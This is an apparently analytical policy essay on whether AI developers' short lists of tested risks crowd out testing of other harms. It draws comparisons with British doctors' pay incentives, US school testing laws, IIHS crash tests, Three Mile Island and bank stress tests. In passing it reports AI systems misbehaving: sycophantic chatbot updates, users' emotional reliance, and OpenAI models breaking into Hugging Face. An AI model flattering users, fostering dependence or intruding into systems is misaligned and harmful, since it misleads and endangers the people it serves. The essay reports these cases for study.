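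This counts against a strong form of displacement, in which listed risks use up all the time and money available for safety. Anthropic could fund a study of a speculative question while testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But a small team can do such work cheaply, and the example gives little reassurance that harms to people with less influence over staff interests will also be studied. Voluntary tests tend to cover faults that developers have already noticed, features they are about to sell and questions they care about. Harms outside these categories can go unmeasured for a long time.

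### How the delays compare

Persuasion is the best comparison for these harms because OpenAI listed it and testing it also requires studies of people. Altman publicly warned about superhuman persuasion in 2023, and OpenAI included the risk in its first list that December.

| Harm | Early public warning | First measurements | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2021 | Anthropic's test in 2022; OpenAI's published test in August 2025 | 1 year; 4 years |
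| Emotional reliance | August 2024 | Study in March 2025; standard test in October 2025 | 7 months; 14 months |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | June 2025 | Outside measurements in January 2026 | 7 months |
| Persuasion (listed by OpenAI) | 2023 | GPT-4o results in August 2024 | 1 year |

The unlisted harms did not always take longer to measure than the listed ones. Researchers published the first study of emotional reliance at least as quickly as OpenAI published its GPT-4o persuasion results. The length of each delay also depends heavily on the starting date chosen. It took about five years from Krueger's concerns in 2020 for emotional reliance to become a standard test.

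A larger difference is whether the tests came before or after serious harm. OpenAI was testing for hacking by March 2023, more than three years before its models broke into Hugging Face. It added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance to its release process only after users had suffered. But these cases are a biased sample, because they became famous when something went wrong. An unlisted harm that a company caught in time would have caused no scandal and might have left no public record. A fair comparison would start with a large set of warnings about both listed and unlisted harms and track what happened after each one.

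Companies also treated uncertain evidence differently depending on the harm. In August 2025, OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. In April, it had released the sycophantic update despite its staff's doubts, because no quantitative evidence supported them. It promised afterwards to let behavioural faults block a launch even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. The faster version of GPT-5.1 later scored slightly worse on mental health than its predecessor, but OpenAI released it and said it would keep investigating.

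## What happened to unmeasured work in health care, schools and car safety

AI developers publish too little about their staff and budgets for outsiders to tell whether work on listed risks replaced other tests. Researchers have had better data on British family doctors, American teachers and carmakers. All three groups have worked under schemes that rewarded some results and ignored others, and in each case someone measured what the scheme ignored.

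### Paying family doctors for chosen tasks

In April 2004, the UK began paying family doctors for meeting targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme had 76 clinical indicators and 70 on organisation and patients' experience. One clinical indicator, for example, was the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure a practice had recorded. Up to 25% of doctors' income depended on the results.

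Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, tested whether doctors then neglected the care that earned them nothing extra. They studied the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices and chose 42 activities, 23 paid and 19 unpaid. They left out any activity for which the medical evidence had changed substantially, since that might have changed what doctors did. For each activity, they extended the trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared it with what doctors did in the scheme's first and third years. The extended trend is an estimate of M₀, the amount of care patients would have received without the scheme.

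The table shows how far care was above or below that trend, in percentage points.

| Type of care | First year (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement, such as recording blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Care that earned no payment stayed on its trend in the first year, within the margin of error, but had fallen below it by the third. The shortfall was much larger for measurement than for prescribing.

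Two of the unpaid activities show how this method separates displacement from neglect. About 1.4% of women over 50 with depression had a record of a thyroid test before the scheme, and 1.1% had one in its third year. Doctors had hardly ever recorded this test, so its near absence under the scheme is almost entirely neglect. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 25% in 2000–01 to 78% in 2006–07, but it would have reached 91% if the earlier trend had continued. The 13-point shortfall is possible displacement, which a simple comparison of the two dates would miss.

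This may not be displacement, because the trend might have flattened anyway once doctors had tested the patients who were easiest to reach. Six of the 23 paid activities were also below their projected trends by the scheme's third year. The payments are unlikely to have drawn doctors away from the care they rewarded, so some of the projections were probably too high. The scheme also began everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it for comparison. As a partial check, Doran and colleagues used the first two years of data to predict the third, all from before the payments began, and found only small errors.

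The timing is also hard to explain as a simple shift of doctors' time from unpaid to paid work, because paid care improved fastest in the first year and unpaid care suffered only later. Practices may have reorganised around the targets gradually, which would explain the delay. Doran and colleagues suspect that computer prompts reminding doctors of paid tasks during consultations made the effect on unpaid care worse.

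In *sad fact widely known*, a 2011 exchange of letters in the BMJ, Doran disputed another possible explanation, that doctors had always cared more about the activities the scheme went on to reward. He replied that the four activities doctors had performed most reliably before the scheme were all ones it did not pay for, and that it would be "an extraordinary coincidence" if doctors had changed their priorities just as the payments arrived.

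Some unpaid work also improved. Doctors recorded the weight of 77% of patients with osteoarthritis in the third year, compared with a projected 70%, without being paid to do so. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found several such "halo effects", in which paying for a task in one group of patients, such as advice on giving up smoking, improved the same task in others. However, patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, and many staff told interviewers that they paid less attention to unpaid work and to patients' own concerns. The review found only one study with usable figures on unpaid care, by Doran and colleagues, so the main estimate of displacement has not been independently checked.

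### When the payments stopped

England ended many of the payments in 2014. Minchin and colleagues (2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and changed little on the six. Scotland abandoned the whole scheme in 2016, and Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared Scotland with England in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*. Ho and colleagues examined 31 indicators from studies of withdrawal and found that the typical one was 10.7 points below its expected level after one year and 12.8 points below after three.

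*Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) examines payments for checking the weight, cholesterol and alcohol use of people with serious mental illness, which officials removed and later restored. The number of checks fell immediately when the payments stopped and rose immediately when they resumed. This is better evidence that a list affects work than OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion, because individual doctors did not choose what the scheme paid for.

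Some of the decline was probably in record-keeping rather than care. Recorded performance fell by a median of 36.6 points in the first year for complex tasks such as diabetic foot checks, but by only 3.2 points for treatments such as vaccination. A doctor can give advice or examine a foot without recording it, just as a developer can run a test without publishing it.

Ending the payments could also have tested for displacement. If the payments had drawn doctors away from care the scheme did not reward, that care should have recovered once the payments stopped. Ho and colleagues have figures for that care only around the scheme's start, so they cannot say whether it recovered.

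### Teaching what the tests cover

American schools show more closely how people divide a fixed amount of time. In 1996–97, Chicago began using maths and reading results to decide which pupils in certain grades could move up. It put schools with very low reading scores on probation, with their teachers' jobs at risk. Pupils also sat science and social studies exams, but those results had no consequences.

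In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) found that scores rose by 0.234 standard deviations in maths and 0.172 in reading, but by only 0.075 in science and 0.050 in social studies. The maths gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, while the social studies gain would move the same pupil only to about the 52nd.

Science and social studies therefore improved too, but more slowly than maths and reading. This could be displacement, if they would otherwise have improved faster, or spillover, if better reading helped pupils in every subject. Jacob compared maths and reading with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities, but the comparison of the four subjects includes neither check. The weakest pupils gained significantly less than their classmates in science and social studies, as we would expect if teachers gave up those lessons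 to get struggling pupils through maths and reading.

Teaching also narrowed within maths. Pupils improved more than twice as much on basic skills as on complex ones such as estimation and solving word problems, and their scores on a separate state exam showed no comparable jump. Similarly, within a listed AI risk, a developer could become very good at running one kind of hacking exercise but learn little about other ways its model could be misused.

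The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 brought similar pressure to the whole country. It required yearly tests in maths and reading for most younger pupils, and schools that kept missing their targets might have to replace staff. Because the law applied everywhere, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, compared changes in states new to such pressure with changes in states that already had similar systems, where the law made little difference.

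The estimates come from surveys that had asked elementary and middle school teachers the same questions about their hours since 1993–94. By 2007–08, the law had raised the share of core teaching time spent on maths and English by 3.6 percentage points. The share for science fell by 1.7 points and the share for social studies by 1.9, although the science estimate is less certain. Total teaching time in the four subjects did not change significantly. In a typical week, with almost 22 hours of teaching in these subjects, science would lose about 22 minutes and social studies about 25, roughly a seventh of the time each had received before.

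This is the clearest case of displacement in the three fields, because the study has both a comparison group and a direct measure of the scarce resource. The finding still depends on the assumption that nothing else changed in the newly affected states at the same time.

Youth Today's *Choices, Changes and Challenges* (2007) reports that, in a survey by the Center on Education Policy, more than four in ten districts said they had cut time for other subjects, or for lunch or recess. Those districts reported an average cut of 31%. If the other districts cut nothing, the average across all districts would be at least 12%, which is close to what Dee and colleagues found for science and social studies.

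Less time on science did not clearly lead to less learning. Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, in *Under Pressure*, compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because their states had set different rules. Greater pressure either had no effect on pupils' results in science, maths and reading or improved them. Schools may have taught science more efficiently, or better reading may have helped pupils learn it. However, every school in the study was under the same law, so the comparison would miss any harm the law did to all of them equally.

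Adding a subject to the tests used to judge schools seems to have protected the time spent teaching it. Judson (2013), in *The relationship between time allocated for science in elementary schools and state*, found that fourth-grade teachers were more likely to spend at least four hours a week on science in states that counted science results. Teachers in those states spent as much time on maths and reading as teachers elsewhere. The extra hours may have come from art, social studies or a longer day. States that already valued science may also have been more likely to count it, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

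### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by insurers, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. This imitates a collision in which a front corner of the car hits a tree or pole and the impact misses the main structure built to absorb it. IIHS chose the driver's side because cars always have a driver but often have no passenger.

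Carmakers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of "good". IIHS next crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure caved in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than it had on the driver's side.

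The difference was often invisible from outside. Two of the SUVs looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off but protected the passenger less well than the driver, which only a passenger-side crash test could reveal. IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or thicker materials on the driver's side alone.

The results are good evidence that the test directed carmakers' work, since some carmakers strengthened the side it covered. But the study compared two sides of the same cars, not the passenger's side before and after 2012. If a car scored 3 out of 10 on both sides in 2011, and the driver's side then rose to 8 while the passenger's stayed at 3, the passenger would be no worse off than before. The test would have displaced protection only if, without it, the maker would have raised the passenger's side too, perhaps to 5. Otherwise, the maker was already neglecting the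 passenger's side, and this became visible when the driver's side improved.

IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. A manufacturer that strengthened the driver's side of two models instead of both sides of one may have saved more lives, at least at first. The case for short risk lists is similar and has the same weakness, because someone still has to deal with what was left out.

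Results differed for an older IIHS crash test, which covers 40% of the car's width and was also run only on the driver's side. When engineers tried it on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did well. IIHS explained that many models are sold around the world, and that countries where the driver sits on the right run the same kind of test on that side. Only IIHS ran the newer test. For AI, this suggests that several regulators with different lists could cover more harms than one regulator, as long as developers sell the same model everywhere.

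IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result there to win the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, though some needed better airbags and seat belts. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reported that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round, compared with one of seven in 2016. The new rating probably contributed to the improvement, but the two groups may have included different models, and newer designs may have been better anyway.

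IIHS already avoided this problem in its roof-strength test by picking which side to test at random, so carmakers have to reinforce both, as Mays explains in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. This works because both sides of a roof need nearly the same test. A regulator who chose at random between testing AI systems for bias and testing them for emotional dependence would first need a sound test for each.

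### How far the comparison with AI holds

The doctors and schools had much stronger reasons to concentrate on what was measured than most AI developers have. British practices earned more when their results improved, and American schools could lose staff when theirs did not. The EU Code mainly requires developers to carry out an assessment, and they can comply whether the model scores high or low. This suggests that AI developers would shift less effort away from unlisted harms. But results still matter to them, since a dangerous one can oblige a developer to add costly safeguards or delay a release, and AI laws can impose fines. Doran and colleagues thought the lack of financial penalties in the British scheme may have limited the damage to care that earned no extra payment.

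Laws that only require disclosure should have even weaker effects. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) describe research by Hanushek and Raymond on the state systems that preceded the federal law. The research found that pupils made significant gains where schools could face consequences for poor results, but not where states only published the results. California's SB 53 is closer to the systems that only published results. If developers respond as schools did, it will draw little testing away from the harms it leaves out, but it will also do little to improve testing for the dangers it names.

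Carmakers changed their designs to score better on a safety rating that had no legal force. Published AI test scores might influence developers in a similar way. But people consider safety when choosing a car, and few choose a chatbot by its results on biological weapons tests. Public ranking is therefore more likely to draw developers towards tests of coding or factual accuracy than towards tests for most of the listed risks.

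A short list leaves out more harms that could lose testing to the listed ones, but it also takes up less of a company's time. The doctors' scheme had 146 indicators, partly to stop practices from focusing too narrowly, whereas the EU Code has four compulsory risks and SB 53 names three kinds of conduct. Moving one evaluator to cyber work also matters less at a company with a hundred evaluators than at one with five.

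Money makes displacement less likely in AI, because a rich company can hire more people, while a teacher cannot add hours to the week. But extra money did not prevent displacement in schools, where science and social studies lost time even though the federal law led districts to spend about $570 more per pupil each year. AI developers may face a similar shortage of time in the last few weeks before a release, when evaluators need the nearly finished model and managers have to read the results. Tests that must be done in those weeks are more likely to be displaced than a long study of users, like the one OpenAI ran with MIT on emotional reliance.

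The older fields also had more existing work to displace. Teachers already taught science every week, and doctors were already testing more patients each year. AI developers had tested for bias since at least 2020, so a list could reduce that work, but few regularly tested for emotional reliance. Testing for reliance looks more like the thyroid tests that doctors hardly ever recorded, although developers might have started it sooner without a list.

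Chicago's pupils continued to sit science exams, so officials could see the results, but teachers still seem to have favoured the subjects whose results carried consequences. A developer might likewise keep publishing bias scores while its engineers worked on the listed risks instead. Counting tests would then show no displacement, even though work on reducing bias had slowed.

The doctors' results also suggest that it may be too early to detect the effects of AI laws. Care that earned no incentive payment showed no overall shortfall after one year but a clear one after three. The EU Code and SB 53 both date from the second half of 2025, so even a well-designed study at the end of 2026 could miss a slow effect. The companies' own lists date from 2023 and have had more time to affect testing. To study them, researchers would need a record of unlisted work from before the lists began, as Doran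 and colleagues had. Outsiders can still test an old model for bias if the developer keeps it available, much as IIHS could crash-test the other side of a car, but this would measure the model's bias, not how much effort its developer put into looking for it.

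## How fixed accident scenarios misled nuclear and bank regulators

Nuclear regulators require a power company to show that its reactor would survive certain accidents, and bank regulators require a large bank to show that it would survive certain recessions. These rules are closer to AI risk lists than the payments to British doctors were, because they specify which dangers a company must study.

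When a disaster happens under a rule that lists fixed accident scenarios, the regulator may have left out the scenario that happened or described it with outdated numbers. Or people may have known about the danger and not acted on it. A longer list would supply a missing scenario, but it would not update old numbers and might not make anyone act.

### The large pipe break and the small leak

American regulators judge a nuclear plant partly by its design-basis accidents, which are imagined accidents that its safety systems must be able to handle. In the 1970s the most important was a sudden, complete break in one of the largest pipes carrying cooling water to the reactor. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and will melt if it loses its water. A large break would drain the water fastest, so engineers saw it as the hardest test of the emergency cooling system and reasoned that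 a plant able to survive it could also survive a smaller leak. By the late 1960s, experts doubted that the containment building around a large reactor could hold in a molten core, which made emergency cooling even more important.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called this fault "extremely small and unimportant". Kemeny chaired the presidential commission that investigated what followed:

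1. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.
2. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.
3. Emergency pumps began adding water. Operators cut back the flow because an instrument suggested that the system was too full.
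4. The leak continued for more than two hours. Part of the core lost its covering of water, and about half of it melted.

A small leak turned out to be a different problem from a large one. After a large break, pressure collapses and emergency water floods in, leaving operators little to do. After a small leak, pressure can stay high enough to keep some of that water out, and the accident lasts long enough for people to misread it.

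The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in October 1979 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid too little attention to small leaks like the one in the accident and to how likely they were. The NRC had concentrated on large breaks. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not warn operators that water would keep escaping until they closed a backup valve.

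But the NRC's rules did cover small leaks. They called for calculations on breaks of several sizes, though reviewers gave the large one most of their attention. In *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, one of the commissioners pointed out that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident beforehand. A federal study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had concluded in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a meltdown.

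In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the core. By March 1979, neither the company nor the NRC had given other plants clear instructions.

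The Three Mile Island accident therefore came mainly from a known danger that nobody acted on. The focus on large breaks probably made action less likely, because reviewers were not used to asking about small leaks. But the President's Commission also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety its primary attention. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. The NRC might therefore have neglected small leaks whatever its design-basis accidents were.

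### Searching for many accidents

After 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better operator training, an instrument that showed the relief valve's true position, and more analysis of small leaks. The NRC's ten-year review reported substantial changes in response to the presidential commission's recommendations and other studies.

Regulators also came to rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Rasmussen's team had used. Analysts start with many possible faults, trace what could go wrong after each one, and multiply the probabilities along each path. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, this path damages the core once in a million years. If a relief valve sticks open once in 50 years, and operators then misread the signs one time in 200, that path damages the core once in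 10,000 years. Core damage is therefore 100 times as likely to start with the stuck valve, a minor fault, as with the broken pipe.

The method had a poor reputation just before the accident. In January 1979 the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary of Rasmussen's study, after outside reviewers found that it understated the uncertainty in its numbers. After the accident, Rogovin and Frampton's *A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public*, the NRC's own inquiry, examined the licensing system and urged the agency to use quantitative risk analysis much more. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant's operator to search for weaknesses particular to that plant, and nearly all of them used probabilistic methods. Analysts can still fail to think of a path to an accident, and their figures for human error are rough, but they no longer assume that the most dramatic accident matters most.

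The equipment and research for large breaks also proved useful for small ones, which is an example of spillover. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island would have kept the core covered if operators had left them running. The containment building, designed to withstand the steam from a large break, kept in most of the radioactive material. A government test reactor in Idaho, built to study large breaks, switched to studying small ones after the accident.

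### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support home lending. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors, and by mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt. A 1992 law set up a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to check every quarter whether each company had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to survive ten bad years. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which came into force in 2002.

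The calculation had four steps:

1. OFHEO built a statistical model of how often borrowers default, using mortgages that lenders had made between 1979 and 1997.
2. It applied the model to the mortgages each company currently held or guaranteed. It assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993.
3. It ran the calculation once with sharply rising interest rates and once with sharply falling ones.
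4. It took the larger of the two capital requirements and added 30% for failures of management and operations.

Economists including Joseph Stiglitz concluded in 2002 that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, they still appeared to have substantially more than they needed. On 6 September the government judged both insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

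Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found that OFHEO had never re-estimated its model with newer data. Even with the true path of house prices and interest rates, the model predicted that about 0.5% of these mortgages would default in the two years after the end of 2007. The actual share was about 2%.

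Borrowers had changed since OFHEO collected its data. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. The table shows the losses OFHEO would have estimated with better versions of the model but the same imagined fall in house prices. The law required capital of at least 0.45% of the value of guaranteed mortgages, so a loss estimate above that would have been a warning.

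| Version of the model | When estimated losses first passed 0.45% | Estimated losses in the third quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.5% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added data such as credit scores and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

OFHEO's scenario also assumed too mild a fall in house prices: 11% from peak to trough, when the real fall was 18%. It even had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are especially likely to default. With the real path of prices, the fullest version of the model would have given a warning by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

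Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for failing to foresee an 18% fall in prices, which had no precedent in the national records. They note that a test harsh enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it saves. They are more critical of the test for assuming that prices would rise at first and for relying on old data.

The main problem was outdated numbers. The list included a housing crash, which the test was meant to prepare the companies for. But the test also left out future lending, because OFHEO considered only the mortgages that the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future lending because any assumptions about it would be speculative.

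OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required that anyone with the right data be able to repeat the test, so OFHEO published every equation and figure as part of the regulation. Any important change then needed a public consultation and clearance from other agencies. A change could also anger the two companies OFHEO regulated, which spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year, and a 2005 budget provision withheld money until the agency replaced its director, who had been investigating Fannie Mae's accounts.

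Frame and colleagues argue that the published model turned the test into a compliance exercise, which gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management and let them take risks the model measured badly. This is close to displacement, since the official test would have replaced work the companies might otherwise have done, but the researchers did not measure that work. They also point to investors' belief that the government would rescue the companies, which would have weakened the incentive to manage risk under any test.

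An earlier warning might not have led to a good outcome either. To raise capital quickly, the companies would probably have had to lend less or charge more, and this could have deepened the housing crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the recession scenario

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. These bonds lose value when rates rise, because new bonds pay more. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year would sell for about $80 per $100 of face value once similar new bonds paid 4%. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

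The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, runs regular stress tests on large banks, but these had concentrated on recessions with low or falling interest rates. In the severe scenario of the Fed's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), unemployment rises to 10%, short-term interest rates stay near zero, and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls to 0.75% before recovering to 1.5%. Falling rates raise the value of the bonds a bank already owns. CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) found that earlier scenarios, apart from those of 2013 and 2015, almost all described recessions with plunging short-term rates.

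The Fed's tests did include some rising rates. In 2022, rates rose gently in its baseline scenario, which resembled the average projections of outside forecasters, and a separate market shock included higher government bond yields. But the baseline did not test banks under hardship, and the shock applied only to banks with large trading operations. By the time the Fed published its 2022 results, some real financial conditions were already tighter than in the severe scenario, according to the American Bankers Association's *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022). In that scenario, mortgage rates peaked at 3.8%.

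In *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (2023), Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, traced the gap to the Fed's written policy on scenarios. The policy requires unemployment to rise rapidly to at least 10% and house prices to fall steeply, conditions that have usually come with low inflation and falling interest rates. The unemployment rule had therefore made it awkward to test for rising rates, though nobody had expressly excluded them.

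Silicon Valley Bank never took the Fed's stress test, so this missing scenario cannot have misled the Fed through the bank's own results. The bank passed $100 billion in average assets in 2021, and its first test would have come in 2024. Without the looser rules that followed a 2018 law, it would have faced the test every year from 2020, according to the Federal Reserve. It would also have had to run its own tests with scenarios suited to its unusual business, and those might have revealed the problem more directly.

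Even a Fed test with rising rates might not have forced the bank to hold more capital. Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calculated that higher rates would also have increased the bank's interest income, offsetting some of the losses on its bonds. Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, suspected Covas of speaking for the industry but thought the point was sound.

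Feldberg preferred a different tool, an international standard that flags a bank if a jump in interest rates would reduce its value by more than 15% of its core capital. Silicon Valley Bank's filings for 2021 showed that a rise of two percentage points would cut the economic value of its equity by 35%. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but the gap is large. Congress had asked American regulators in 1991 to help develop such a standard, and an international committee agreed on one in 2004, but the United States never adopted it.

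The bank's managers and supervisors knew about the danger in any case. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded by assuming customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which improved the figures without reducing the risk. That year they also removed hedges, contracts that protected the bank's income against rising rates. Fed examiners could see the broken limits in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 reviews but issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022.

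The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review lists four causes of the failure. The bank's leaders managed its risks badly, supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable it was, they were slow to make it fix the problems they did find, and looser rules and a less assertive policy hindered supervision. Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the Senate, went further in playing down the tests, arguing that the bank's precarious condition was obvious from its regulatory filings without a stress test.

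Of everything in the three cases, one decision by the bank's supervisors looks most like displacement. They discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023 so that their scarce staff could examine governance and liquidity first. But the supervisors set those priorities themselves after finding serious faults in both areas, and no fixed list forced the choice. Liquidity also mattered, because poor liquidity helped to bring the bank down.

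### When the listed disaster becomes rarer

Defenders of fixed scenarios can argue that disasters come from unexpected directions partly because companies have prepared for the expected ones. Suppose an industry without a list would have ten accidents in a century, nine of them of kinds that a list would cover. If a list prevents eight of those nine, the unlisted share of accidents rises from a tenth to half. An observer might conclude that the list had made unlisted dangers worse, although the number of unlisted accidents had not changed.

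Some evidence suggests that the Fed's tests reduced the dangers they covered. Barr cites research finding that banks subject to the tests were less exposed to common systemic risks. In 2018 the test showed that one firm would be heavily exposed to a few trading partners in a crisis, and the firm promptly addressed the problem after supervisors raised it. But as Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* points out, the three large banks that failed in spring 2023 did not fail because of bad loans or falling rates.

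Passing the test is weaker evidence, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed theirs until just before they collapsed. The nuclear record is hard to interpret too. No commercial reactor has ever suffered a large pipe break of the kind regulators imagined, but such breaks might have been very rare even without the rules. The rules helped most clearly at Three Mile Island, where they made an accident milder, though it was one they had not emphasised.

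Barr also warned that if the Fed tests for the same risks every year, banks may gradually invest less in their own risk management and crowd into assets that the test treats lightly. He did not estimate the size of this effect. He also noted that many banks run a large number of their own scenarios, which counts against the idea that an official scenario stops companies from looking at other risks.

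The Fed has since tried to test for more risks while keeping its main scenario. In 2023 it added an exploratory shock with inflation and rising rates, but only for the trading books of the eight largest banks, as Banking Dive reported. That shock would not have covered losses like Silicon Valley Bank's on its long-term bonds. The main test for 2025 was again a severe recession with stress in property and corporate debt, according to Reg Report's *Commercial, residential real estate strain figures big in latest stress test scenarios* (2025). That November, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed publishing its scenarios for public comment. Public comment could expose mistakes, but Feldberg had warned the year before that more disclosure would make the tests easier to game and harder to change, as it had at OFHEO.

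### Which failure AI risk lists most resemble

Unlisted AI harms most resemble a known danger that nobody acted on. Researchers had described sycophancy, emotional reliance and sexualised images well before each became a scandal, much as engineers had described the stuck valve. Of the three cases, Three Mile Island is the best comparison because regulators there gave most weight to a sudden, extreme event. California's SB 53 has a similar emphasis because of its single-incident rule, but a chatbot that harms users one at a time is more like a slow leak.

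The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear engineers believed that a plant ready for a large break would also be ready for a small one, so preparing for the listed accident gave them false confidence about the unlisted one. Few people would make that argument about AI. A developer that has tested whether its model helps with biological weapons has no reason to think it has learned much about emotional dependence, and if it hasn't tested for dependence, it can tell that the test is missing.

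Outdated numbers are a greater threat to testing for the listed AI risks. A developer could keep using a hacking test that has become too easy, or keep comparing its models with tools from several years ago. The EU Code leaves the details of tests and risk tiers to developers, who can revise them much faster than OFHEO could revise a regulation. If legislators wrote particular tests into law to make companies easier to compare, they would risk repeating OFHEO's mistake.

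The three disasters give less support to critics who worry most about dangers no one has imagined, because in each case someone had described the essential problem in advance. Adding an entry to a list would not have been enough either. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed in a housing crash even though their list already included one. But hindsight makes warnings easy to find. Investigators will notice the one memo that predicted an accident and pass over many others that predicted accidents that never happened. Before March 1979, an NRC official would have had to pick out the Davis-Besse warning from all the other safety problems awaiting attention.

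## Rules that make someone look beyond the list

A rule can keep a short risk list and still make someone responsible for harms outside it. It can require developers to search for further risks, set dates for revising the list, require tests for a changing set of harms, let outside testers choose what to test, or turn reports of harm into new tests. These methods differ mainly in who chooses what to test and who pays for the work.

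### What the EU's open clause has produced

As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have used the EU Code's open clause to identify a systemic risk beyond the four that every signatory must assess.

On 28 May, OpenAI published its policy for complying with the Code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes "structured processes" for identifying risks and says it may consult academics, industry bodies and governments. The risks it identifies are exactly the four in the Code. Its only numerical example of severe harm is California's threshold for harm from a single incident, which a slow harm to mental health would not meet.

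Google also names four domains. One of them, machine learning research and misalignment, overlaps with much of the Code's entry on loss of control. Anthropic lists the Code's four risks in its compliance framework and separately mentions discrimination, child safety and election integrity as other domains it studies. Anthropic therefore looks beyond the list, but there is no sign that it does so because of the open clause.

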